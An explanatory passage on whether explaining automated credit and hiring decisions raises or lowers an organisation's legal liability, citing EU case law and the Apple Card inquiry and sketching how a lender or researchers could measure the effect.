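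Failing to explain a decision can increase an employer's legal risk under European discrimination law. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's highest court considered a pay system so opaque that employees couldn't tell how their pay was set. It held that if women earned less than men on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the same court ruled that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a judge could consider the employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. An employer may therefore have to prove that its hiring model did not discriminate without being able to explain how the model works.

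The EU's Product Liability Directive applies a similar idea to injuries and property damage caused by defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also help a claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving their case because the technology is too complex. Good records of how a system reached its output could rebut or confirm such a presumption.

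Records of reasons helped Goldman Sachs when customers accused it of offering women lower credit limits on its Apple Card than their husbands. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could identify the factors behind each decision that customers complained about. But the regulator also analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants, and this comparison of outcomes was much better evidence that the bank had treated women fairly than its reasons for individual decisions.

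Fewer complaints do not necessarily mean lower liability. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people without giving useful reasons. Of the 100 who complain, 10 win. If the lender explains its refusals, some people accept them and only 60 complain, but those 60 know what to challenge and 15 win. Complaints have fallen by 40%, but successful claims have risen by half. The lender may be worse off, although the five additional winners are presumably people it had wronged.

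Explanations could also reduce the lender's liability. If they led the lender to find and correct its mistakes before anyone sued, both numbers would fall. Explanations might also discourage people with good claims from pursuing them, as with the imagined litigants who became less inclined to appeal after reading about the court's AI. The lender's liability would then fall even though its decisions had not improved.

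### Measuring the effect on liability

The fines in Berlin and Hamburg and the penalties against Uber show that failing to explain can be expensive. They don't show how much explaining saves, because they leave out organisations that explained their decisions and were taken to court anyway, and the many that explained nothing and were not penalised. Comparing fines before and after a new law would also mislead, because a new duty to explain creates a new way to break the law, and fines for breaking it can only rise from zero.

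A lender could test whether fuller explanations reduce its liability. It would give every refused applicant the explanation the law requires, and give a randomly chosen half a fuller one and a copy of their data. It would then have to track complaints, corrections, settlements and court losses for several years. Independent reviewers who didn't know which explanation each applicant had received should also judge which refusals were wrong. Otherwise the lender couldn't tell whether complaints fell because decisions improved or because people gave up.

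The test would have to be large, because few refused applicants complain. If 1% normally do, the lender would need about 35,000 refused applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.8%. Lawsuits are even rarer, so only a very big lender, or several working with a regulator, could measure the effect on court losses directly.

The EU's new right to an explanation of consumer credit assessments offers another opportunity. Because it excludes mortgages, researchers could compare how complaints change for the two kinds of loan:

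effect = (change for consumer loans) − (change for mortgages).

If complaints rose from 50 to 65 per 10,000 refusals for consumer loans and from 40 to 45 for mortgages, the estimated effect would be 10 extra complaints per 10,000 refusals. This assumes that the two complaint rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and a sudden rise in interest rates could easily make that false. The extra complaints might be good news if most were justified, so the researchers would also need to know how many the lenders or the courts upheld.
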